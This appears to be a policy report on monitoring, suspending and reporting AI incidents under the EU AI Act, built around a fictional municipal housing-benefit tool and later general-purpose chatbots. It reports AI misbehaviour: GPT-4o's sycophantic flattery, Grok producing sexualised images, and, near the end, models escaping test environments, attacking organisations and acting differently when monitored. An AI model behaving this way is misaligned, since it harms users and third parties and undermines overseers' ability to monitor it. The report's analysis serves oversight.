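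An audit can be expensive for a small office. Under the model clauses, the buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach. If 40 municipalities share a €40,000 audit equally, each pays €1,000. The buyer may publish the conclusions, which gives the supplier another reason to correct its faults.

The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells thinks the clauses offer buyers far too little. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he points out that the accuracy clause leaves the substance to annexes, and that the annex for accuracy levels is blank. In an earlier comment on commercial clauses from the Society for Computers & Law, he argued that such model clauses settle who does what and who pays, but not how to do it. Suppliers almost always have more bargaining power, so they can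 accept a strict-sounding clause and then weaken it through the technical definitions. He would prefer binding external requirements that contracts could refer to.

This criticism seems right for a welfare office that negotiates alone. Forty municipalities that buy together could fill in the annexes once and have much more bargaining power. They could also borrow a term from the Society's clauses that the EU's clauses lack, a duty to go back to an earlier version of the system if it malfunctions.

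### What blocks reporting, and how to remove it

Even a detailed contract won't help if staff don't report events. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues (2026) combined 19 studies of health care staff and the reporting of medical device events. On average, 94% of staff agreed that reporting improves patient safety, but only 17% had ever reported an event, and 42% did not know that the national reporting programme existed. Eighteen of the studies came from India and one from Saudi Arabia, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Some staff may also have reported nothing because they never saw an event.

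US doctors gave similar reasons in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*. Asked why they might not report, 68% cited not knowing how, 68% a lack of time and 55% not knowing that they should. More were willing to tell their own health system (85%) than the FDA (67%). A welfare office could therefore appoint one person to receive all reports of suspected faults and pass them to the vendor. A report button in the tool could fill in the date, version and office automatically, which would save time and prevent many of the gaps found in the device reports.

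Trade secrets give the vendor a reason, or an excuse, to withhold details. The Act protects them when a provider has to help a company that takes over its role. But a useful warning rarely requires revealing trade secrets. For example, a vendor can warn that "version 4.3 may ignore the second page of a lease" without disclosing how the model works. The contract can list information that the vendor may never treat as confidential, such as known faults, affected versions and test results by group. An independent auditor can examine more sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement and report only the conclusions. Municipalities should refuse any term that stops them from discussing faults with one another or with a regulator.

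Data protection law can prevent deployers from sending information to providers. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A vendor that runs the tool for a municipality is usually a processor, but if it analyses applicants' files for its own monitoring, it may become a controller and need its own legal basis. A municipality that is unsure may decide to send nothing. Sending anonymous totals avoids most of the problem. For the few cases in which the vendor must see a document, the contract can state each party's role, the purpose, what the municipality blacks out and when the vendor deletes its copy.

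Both parties may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. A municipality that reports 20 wrongful refusals has documented 20 possible claims, and a vendor that warns its 40 customers may face complaints from all of them just before their contracts come up for renewal. The model clauses make the supplier cover claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights", so it is unclear who would pay for a wrongful refusal. The parties should settle that question separately. They can also agree that a report is not an admission of fault or grounds for ending the contract, and that a late report carries a penalty. Such terms should not limit what applicants can claim.

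If the vendor misses a deadline for replying, the contract can let the municipality take the matter to a named manager, inform the other 39 municipalities and withhold part of the fee. The municipality can stop using the tool for the affected cases without waiting for an answer. If it cannot reach the vendor about a serious incident, the Act's reporting rules for providers apply to the municipality, with the necessary changes. If a municipality does not send its monthly return, the vendor should record the return as missing, not as zero complaints, and call the office.

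## Suspending, correcting and reporting serious incidents

Most faults in the housing tool need only a message to the vendor and a correction. But if a fault could violate people's rights, the AI Act requires the municipality to stop using the tool and tell the regulator. If the fault has already violated someone's rights, a reporting deadline may already have started. The municipality therefore has to classify a suspected harm within hours, usually before anyone knows the cause.

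### Fault, risk or serious incident

A municipality could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the time, the version and the cases concerned, and stop deleting logs.
2. Ask whether anyone has already suffered a harm listed in Article 3(49), and whether the tool may have contributed. If so, treat the event as a serious incident.
3. If not, ask whether further use could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If so, treat the tool as presenting a risk under Article 79(1).
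4. Otherwise, treat the event as an ordinary fault and report it to the vendor as the contract provides.
5. Ask the same questions again whenever new facts arrive.

| | Ordinary fault | Risk under Article 79(1) | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The tool displays dates in the wrong format | The tool often wrongly recommends refusal in one district, but caseworkers have caught every error so far | The municipality has refused people there who were entitled to the benefit, most of them from one ethnic minority |
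| Deployer | Reports it under the contract | Informs the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspends use | Immediately informs the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority |
| Provider | Corrects it | Immediately investigates, with the deployer's help, and informs the authority | Reports within 15, 10 or 2 days, investigates and corrects |

A serious incident usually reveals a continuing risk as well, in which case the municipality has both sets of duties.

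Article 79(1) takes its test from EU product law. A product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose and foreseeable use. An error rate of 5% that the vendor has disclosed and caseworkers mostly correct may be acceptable under this test, but an error rate of 40% in one district would not be. The deployer needs only a "reason to consider" that the risk exists, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

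The duty to suspend covers risks from using the system according to the instructions. Its wording does not cover a municipality that uses the scores to select people for fraud checks, but the municipality must stop anyway because this use breaches the instructions.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

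- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

For a welfare office, the third is the most likely. It requires a breach of EU law, and a mistake about one applicant's rent may breach only the national rules on housing benefit. If such mistakes put people of one ethnic origin at a disadvantage, they may also breach EU equality law, which covers social protection. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) calls this part of the definition hard to test. Anyone using it as a trigger must first list the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in the developer's data. A municipality with a good FRIA has already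 done some of this work.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats a malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a doctor relies on a faulty image analysis or a bank refuses a loan because a system wrongly flagged the customer. By the same reasoning, the housing tool can cause a wrongful refusal even though a caseworker signed the decision.

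The Commission would exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors. A vendor might therefore argue that a careful caseworker would have noticed the mistake. This argument is weak if caseworkers routinely confirm recommendations, because a provider should expect them to do so.

It is less clear whether a rule that works as planned can count as an incident. The Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The rule that requests extra proof from people with more than three addresses may discriminate against refugees, but it works as planned. However, one of the draft's examples of a reportable breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity, whether or not its developer planned this. The final guidance should clarify this. Even if such a rule is not an incident, Article 82 lets the authority order measures against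 a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

### Deadlines, and the status of the guidance

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the incident. The table shows the final deadlines, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of serious incident | Latest report |
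|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Reports go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the amended Article 75, they go instead to the Commission's AI Office if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, with some exceptions.

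It is not quite clear whose awareness of an incident starts the 15-day reporting period. The Act mentions both the provider and the deployer, but the draft guidance mentions only the provider when it explains the limit. If a municipality (the deployer) identifies an incident on 7 June but the vendor (the provider) first hears of it on 12 June, the period ends on either 22 or 27 June, so the vendor should report by 22 June.

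The Act requires deployers to report serious incidents "immediately" but sets no deadline in days. The European Commission interprets this as within 24 hours. It would also treat a provider as unreachable if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, and the provider's duties would then pass to the deployer. A municipality that writes to its vendor on a Friday evening and gets no reply could therefore take on the vendor's duties on Saturday. It would have to report the incident and investigate a system whose workings it cannot inspect. Including an emergency telephone number in the contract would prevent most such cases.

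Deployers have 24 hours to report a serious incident, and providers have 15 days. AFME, the lobby group for Europe's banks and other financial firms, objected to this difference in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). But a day is enough for a deployer to make a telephone call and send a short message, since it only has to pass on what it knows, whereas the provider has to examine whether its system was the cause. AFME also asked that deployers not have to report an incident that the provider has already reported. This would save work but leave the authority dependent on the provider's account.

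None of this guidance is final. The European Commission was due to issue it by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka still listed only the draft after the Omnibus had changed the dates, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The draft also contains blanks, including one in the list of situations where a deployer cannot reach the provider. Municipalities can plan around the 24-hour period, but the Commission may still change it.

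### A timeline for the housing tool

Suppose the Act already applies to the tool. On 3 April 2028 the vendor installs a new address register, which wrongly lists a group of converted barracks in one town's harbour district as commercial buildings. The tool treats leases in these buildings as business leases and recommends refusal. Each month, 20 of the town's 200 applicants live in the district. The tool wrongly recommends refusing 8 of them, caseworkers correct 2 of the recommendations, and the municipality refuses the other 6 applicants.

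| Date in 2028 | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 June | A second caseworker, reviewing files, finds two wrongful refusals from the district. The head of the welfare office suspends the tool, keeps all logs, and informs the vendor and the authority of a risk | Art. 26(5) |
| Wednesday 7 June, 11:00 | Staff have rechecked the district's refusals since April and found 12 wrongful ones, 10 of them to members of one ethnic minority. The municipality reports a serious incident to the vendor, then to the authority | Art. 26(5); 24 hours in the draft |
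| Thursday 8 June, 11:00 | If the vendor has not answered, its duties pass to the municipality | Art. 26(5); draft |
| Friday 9 June | The vendor reproduces the fault with invented leases, sends the authority an incomplete first report and warns the other 39 municipalities | Arts. 20 and 73 |
| Friday 16 June | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures | Art. 73(8) |
| Thursday 22 June | Last day for the vendor's report if the cause had still been unclear | Art. 73(2) |
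| Monday 26 June | The vendor delivers a tested correction and the complete report; the municipality begins its own tests | Arts. 20 and 73 |
| Friday 14 July | All 12 applicants have new decisions and back payments | Municipality's own commitment in its FRIA |

The vendor establishes the cause on 9 June and must then report immediately rather than wait until 22 June. If one of the 12 had died because of the refusal, the latest reporting date would have been 17 June. The authority must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, and notify the Commission.

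A person found this fault, although the vendor had automatic checks. This is common elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Correcting the system without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the vendor replaced the address register on 9 June without informing them, it might be impossible to show afterwards which buildings had been misclassified or when the error began.

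The European Commission would require providers to inform the authority before making any change that could hinder its assessment, such as updating software, changing settings, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools or editing log files. AFME objected that fixing an incident normally involves updates and new settings, and wanted the rule to cover only changes that may "significantly" affect an investigation. The concern is reasonable, but the Act doesn't require providers to wait for permission once they have informed the authority. They can save a complete copy of the faulty version, notify the authority and install the correction on the same day.

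The copy should include the model, the settings, the address register and the logs. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need the organisational context, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. For the harbour district, the vendor should keep the test results from before the update and the name of the person who approved the release. The municipality should keep its override records, staff rota and FRIA.

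Under Article 20, the provider can take corrective action by bringing the system into conformity with the Act, disabling it, withdrawing it or recalling it. Withdrawal stops further supply, so on its own it would not help a municipality that already has the tool. A recall covers systems already in use, and can mean taking them back or switching them off. For the barracks, the vendor could return to the old register within hours and repair the new one later. The vendor must also inform the other 39 municipalities, because some may have converted buildings too.

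If the authority evaluates the tool and finds that it breaches the Act, it gives the vendor at most 15 working days to correct the breach. If the vendor's correction is inadequate by then, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the tool in its own country.

### When stopping also harms people

Suspending the tool protects the applicants in the harbour district but delays everyone else's decisions. If a decision takes 40 minutes with the tool and 50 without it, municipal staff who can make at most 200 decisions a month with the tool can make only 160 without it.

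| Option | Wrongful refusals from this fault each month | Applications left waiting each month |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 6 | 0 |
| Continue, with a second caseworker checking every refusal in the district for 15 minutes | 1 | 6 |
| Decide the district's applications without the tool | 0 | 5 |
| Suspend the tool completely | 0 | 40 |

The second row assumes 16 refusals to check and a second caseworker who catches 5 of the 6 errors. The extra checks take slightly more time than deciding without the tool, and still miss one error. Restricting the tool looks best only if the fault affects nobody outside the district, and on 6 June the municipality does not know whether that is true. It should suspend the tool completely until the vendor has found the cause, then consider using it again for the rest of the town.

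The Act leaves less room for this than the table suggests. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend the use of "that system". It doesn't mention partial suspension or an exception for cases where stopping does more harm. The municipality could argue that the tool no longer presents a risk once staff handle the district by hand. This reading seems sensible but is untested, so the municipality should submit its plan and reasons to the authority before resuming partial use.

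The lack of an exception matters more in a hospital. If a model that warns of sepsis works poorly for one group of patients, switching it off for everyone could lead to deaths. A hospital might keep the alerts for other patients and have nurses check the affected group more often. The final guidance should specify whether a deployer may do this while the authority decides.

To suspend the tool on the day it finds a fault, a municipality needs staff who can still decide applications without it, a list of urgent cases such as families facing eviction, and someone with the authority to stop and restart the tool. The municipality should restart the tool only after the vendor has explained the cause of the fault and the municipality has tested the correction on its own applications.

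Organisations often act too late. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the AI incidents it examined, but described these actions as largely reactive. It found continuous monitoring in only 9.4%. Some organisations may have monitored their systems without leaving any public trace, so 9.4% is probably too low.

### Whether only large-scale breaches count

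The most disputed part of the draft concerns breaches of fundamental rights. Under Article 3(49), an incident affecting health, infrastructure, property or the environment is serious only if it causes death, serious harm or serious disruption, but any breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights qualifies. The European Commission nevertheless wants providers to report only breaches that "significantly interfere" with Charter rights "on a large scale". It reasons that Article 73 concerns serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

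The housing tool shows why a filter is useful. Even with careful caseworkers, each of the 40 municipalities makes 2 wrong decisions a month, or 960 a year in total. If each one led to a report, the authority would receive 960 reports a year about a single product and have to take appropriate measures within seven days each time. It could easily overlook the report about the harbour district. Not every wrong decision breaches EU law, but if even a tenth did, the authority would receive almost two reports a week.

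But fundamental rights belong to individuals, and a single breach can be grave. Suppose the tool confuses a mother with another woman of the same name, the municipality refuses the mother's application because of the other woman's income, and she and her children lose their home before the appeal. Under the draft's interpretation, this would not be reportable as a rights breach, so the vendor would have to report it only if it fitted another part of the definition, such as serious harm to health.

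A court might reject the draft guidance's "large scale" threshold, because those words do not appear in Article 3(49) and guidance cannot change the law. The draft is also inconsistent, since one of its examples of indirect causation is a single person who is denied a loan. AFME noticed the same inconsistency, but it wanted objective criteria for scale and asked whether the threshold applies to deployers.

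That last question matters because a deployer often cannot see the scale of a breach. The overtime error, for example, was visible only in the combined data of all 40 municipalities. If each municipality waited for a large-scale breach before telling the vendor, nobody would find one. A sensible rule would have deployers report every suspected breach to the provider and let the provider judge its scale.

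The harbour district is a borderline case. Only twelve people are affected, but the draft's examples include a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. *Designing escalation criteria* suggests looking at the EU's rules on computer failures in finance, known as DORA, which use measurable limits such as 10% of users or 100,000 clients. Whether the fault exceeded a 10% limit would depend on the group measured, since it leads to the wrongful refusal of 3% of the town's applicants but 30% of those in the district. For discrimination, the relevant rate is the one within the affected group, as in the FRIA.

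A better test would cover breaches that are either widespread or grave. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts a "serious violation of human rights" as a serious AI incident and sets no minimum number of victims. The Commission wants to follow OECD definitions where possible. The vendor would then report both the harbour district case and that of the family that lost its home, but not a refusal that the municipality corrected within a week. People would still disagree about what is grave, as they do about the ratings in a FRIA.

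### Near misses

Each month, caseworkers in the harbour district corrected 2 of the tool's 8 wrong recommendations. Those 2 were near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. They are not serious incidents under Article 3(49), which requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues contrast this definition with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that also accepts near misses. They note that other high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for this.

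Near misses can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. If caseworkers had reported the first two corrections in April, the vendor might have found the fault two months earlier, when the municipality had wrongly refused few or no people.

Near misses can still trigger duties under the Act. If they give the municipality reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the authority. The vendor must also inform the authority under Article 20. These duties apply regardless of scale, and they also cover the case of the mother who lost her home, if the confusion of names could happen again. But a risk notice does not trigger Article 73's seven-day limit for the authority or the authority's duty to notify the Commission, so other countries may not learn of the fault. If staff treat each correction as routine, nobody sends a notice.

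Requiring a report of every near miss would go too far, since the tool produces hundreds a month across the 40 municipalities. EU cybersecurity law makes reporting near misses voluntary. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) considers this sensible, because mandatory reporting would probably have required large investments and much coordination.

Voluntary reporting works only if people are not afraid to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, and how limited immunity from enforcement encourages people to come forward. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the researcher Chatzipanagiotis wants the AI Act's reporting system to follow aviation by separating reports from liability and having independent bodies investigate. For the housing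 tool, an independent body could collect reports of near misses from all 40 municipalities and publish the patterns it finds. Any protection should cover the person who reports but should not stop a wrongly refused applicant from using the facts in an appeal.

### Reports under other laws

One event can require several reports. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach, meaning a security failure that exposes, alters or destroys personal data. The harbour district case involved no security failure, so only the AI Act would require a report, although AFME argues that reports on fundamental rights would duplicate GDPR reports. If a hacker had altered the address register, both laws could apply. The cybersecurity directive NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final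 report a month after that. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. For medical devices, and for listed high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the AI Act requires reports only on breaches of fundamental rights. AFME would prefer a single report for all these laws. Until the EU offers one, the vendor can keep one record of the facts and a list of who must receive a report and by when.

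## Chatbots, agents and other systems built on general-purpose models

So far the housing tool has only recommended decisions to caseworkers. Suppose the vendor also adds a chat assistant, built on another company's general-purpose model, to the municipalities' websites to answer questions about housing benefit. Applicants are now end users too. If the assistant wrongly tells people with several jobs that they earn too much, some of them will never apply. Approval rates, overrides and appeals would not reveal this, because they only cover people who applied.

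### Who can see the conversations

Four parties are now involved. The model provider trains the general-purpose model. The application provider, here the housing vendor, adds instructions, documents and a user interface. The municipality deploys the assistant, and the applicant talks to it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while the other companies in the chain better understand the setting in which the system is used.

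What each party can observe depends on where the model runs and who stores the conversations. In a hosted arrangement, the assistant sends every question to the model provider's servers, where the model runs. Alternatively, the vendor downloads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and runs the model itself.

| | Hosted, model provider stores conversations | Hosted, model provider stores nothing | Downloaded weights |
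|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can search old conversations, but does not know what the applicant did next | Can screen messages as they arrive and keep counts | Sees nothing unless someone reports it |
| Vendor | Its own instructions, and any conversations it keeps | The same | The same, and it can also inspect the model |
| Municipality | Applications, complaints and whatever the vendor shares | The same | The same, or everything if it runs the model itself |
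| Applicant | Their own conversation | Their own conversation | Their own conversation |
| Correcting the model | Provider changes it for everyone at once | Provider changes it for everyone at once | Everyone who runs a copy must replace it |

Storing conversations matters because people often learn only later what to look for in them. Suppose a caseworker discovers in June that the assistant has been giving wrong answers about overtime since March. If someone kept the conversations, the vendor can count the people who got those answers and perhaps invite them to apply. Otherwise, the vendor can only correct the assistant and publish a notice.

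But the conversations may mention debts, illness or a violent partner, so storing them is itself a risk. A reasonable compromise is for the model provider to store nothing and the vendor to keep the conversations for a few months, under rules that the municipality sets. The contract must then make the vendor responsible for the monitoring that the model provider can no longer do.

Downloading the model's weights protects applicants' privacy best and prevents the model from changing without the vendor's knowledge. But the model provider can't recall a faulty model once others have copied it.

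### Studying conversations in aggregate

A company can't read millions of stored conversations, and its users would not want it to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a way to look for patterns instead. Applied to the housing assistant, the method would work as follows.

1. Take a random sample of conversations.
2. Have a language model summarise each one, including what the user wanted, and leave out personal details.
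3. Convert each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and group summaries whose numbers are close together.
4. Have a model write a title and description for each group, such as "questions about income from several jobs".
5. Discard groups that contain too few people, and have a model check the rest for details that could identify someone.
6. Arrange the groups into broader topics, which analysts browse instead of reading the conversations.

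In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, the method recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. It also revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time could have missed the abuse.

The privacy safeguards also limit what the method can find. Suppose the 40 municipal assistants hold 20,000 conversations a month and 30 people get the wrong answer about overtime. If the minimum group size is 50, that group would not appear. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal it, but also make it easier to recognise someone in a small group.

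The summarising model may also make the same mistake as the assistant. If neither model has correct information about how the benefit rules treat overtime, the summary will describe a wrong answer as helpful. The vendor can use the method to learn that many applicants ask about overtime, but a caseworker still has to check a sample of the answers.

Later work used similar techniques to study harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that other people were persecuting them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. A rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 5,000 conversations a day on a service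 that handles 10 million. The researchers could judge only the potential for harm, because they did not know what users did after the chat.

They also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. User ratings are therefore a poor safeguard against a model that tells people what they want to hear, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already learned.

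### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

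| Check | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of the model's abilities | Generally good | Favoured release |
| Trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new version | Favoured release |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave this less weight than the other results |
| Specific test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one | None |

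The problem came partly from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it also measured what users liked.

Users then exposed the fault by posting their conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that weekend and began to restore the earlier version on 28 April, three days after the release. By then the fault may have reached a large share of ChatGPT's weekly users, whom OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts at 500 million.

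Users could discover the model's flattery because it is visible in a single conversation, unlike a gap in approval rates. But the people who complained were probably not those at greatest risk, since someone who believes the model's praise for a dangerous plan has no reason to report it.

OpenAI's first statement promised better training, more safeguards and more ways for users to give feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had called that statement thin, but he welcomed the second one and compared it to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025). In the second statement, OpenAI committed to treating problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is testers' judgement rather than a number. It also planned to test for sycophancy, run a trial phase for volunteers and announce smaller updates.

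Companies that build on a general-purpose model need their own version of the missing test for whether it agrees with users too readily. The housing vendor could write test conversations in which fictional applicants insist, first politely and then angrily, that their overtime does not count as income. If the assistant starts to agree with them after an update, even though the rules count overtime, the update has made it too agreeable.

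### What figures on users in distress can show

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of users who show signs of distress when they use ChatGPT (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*). The last column multiplies those shares by the 800 million weekly users that the company reported that month.

| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
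|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures matter because no hospital or regulator could have produced them. They do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people may turn to it because they are already ill or lonely, and some may get useful help. To find out whether ChatGPT makes users' distress worse, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

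The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are in danger, and an automated detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The reported rate would be about 0.23% instead of the true 0.15%, and more than four in ten of the people flagged would not be in danger. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that its estimates might change considerably.

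OpenAI also reported that an updated version of its GPT-5 model responded as desired in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The improvement is encouraging, but the test measures the model's replies, not outcomes for users. To learn about those, OpenAI would need data from outside the chat, such as reports from crisis services or follow-up surveys of users who agree to take part.

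### Grok and the people who were not users

The people a chatbot harms may never use it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

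The two totals differ partly because the Center also counted images of men and children. Its estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The Center did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not determine how many of the people shown had consented.

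The people in the photographs could not easily detect the problem. Some had no account on X, and each could at best find the images of herself. Outside researchers could count the images only because Grok posted them publicly. If users had made them in a private app, only the company could have counted them.

xAI and X had all the relevant information. They belonged to the same group and held the requests, the original photographs and the results. A daily count of requests containing words such as "bikini" would probably have shown the surge within hours. In this case, unlike the overtime error, nobody had to combine data from separate organisations. Yet X restricted the public image function to paying subscribers only on 9 January 2026, and announced broader limits on editing pictures of real people on 14 January. A company can have complete data and still respond slowly.

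Regulators relied mainly on laws other than the AI Act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions. Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry in February. Data protection law is suited to this kind of harm because it protects people in photographs whether or not they use the service.

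The housing assistant has a smaller version of the same problem. An applicant may tell it about a former partner's income or a neighbour's debts, and those people are not there to correct a mistake. They need a way to complain that does not require an account or a case number.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and their risks could spread widely through the products that use them. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can fulfil these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a provider that follows the code is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but it may comply in another way.

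Under the code, providers have to keep gathering information after release, for example from user feedback, incident reports and independent evaluators. They can also analyse records of use with methods that protect privacy, such as the one described above. If the risk is unacceptable, they have to restrict the model or add safeguards, then assess it again.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. These are similar to the deadlines for high-risk systems, with an extra category for cybersecurity.

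| Incident in which the model was involved | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider has to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

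The code's main weakness for users and affected people is that it focuses on four risks, which every provider that follows it must assess: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sycophancy might count as manipulation in extreme cases, but sexualised images of real people fit none of the four. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more room to decide that a particular harm is not systemic. Wrong advice about housing benefit in one country would almost certainly not qualify as systemic, so the vendor and the municipalities would have to monitor for it themselves.

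The code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these commitments, lists four responsibilities that a provider has to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. Someone outside the product team who was responsible for assurance could have asked the company to delay the GPT-4o update until it had investigated the testers' doubts.

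### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

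The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. The housing vendor could use the last one if its supplier refused to explain a change in the model. These channels give the office a source of information besides the model providers' own accounts.

Its first major test concerned incidents during internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October, the AI Office requested information from both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

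*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked more questions in November about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If a model does more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, or behaves differently when it detects a test, those checks become less informative, which affects everyone who relies on the provider's monitoring. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently otherwise. Monitoring a model's actions, such as which websites it contacted, does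 not depend on its written reasoning.

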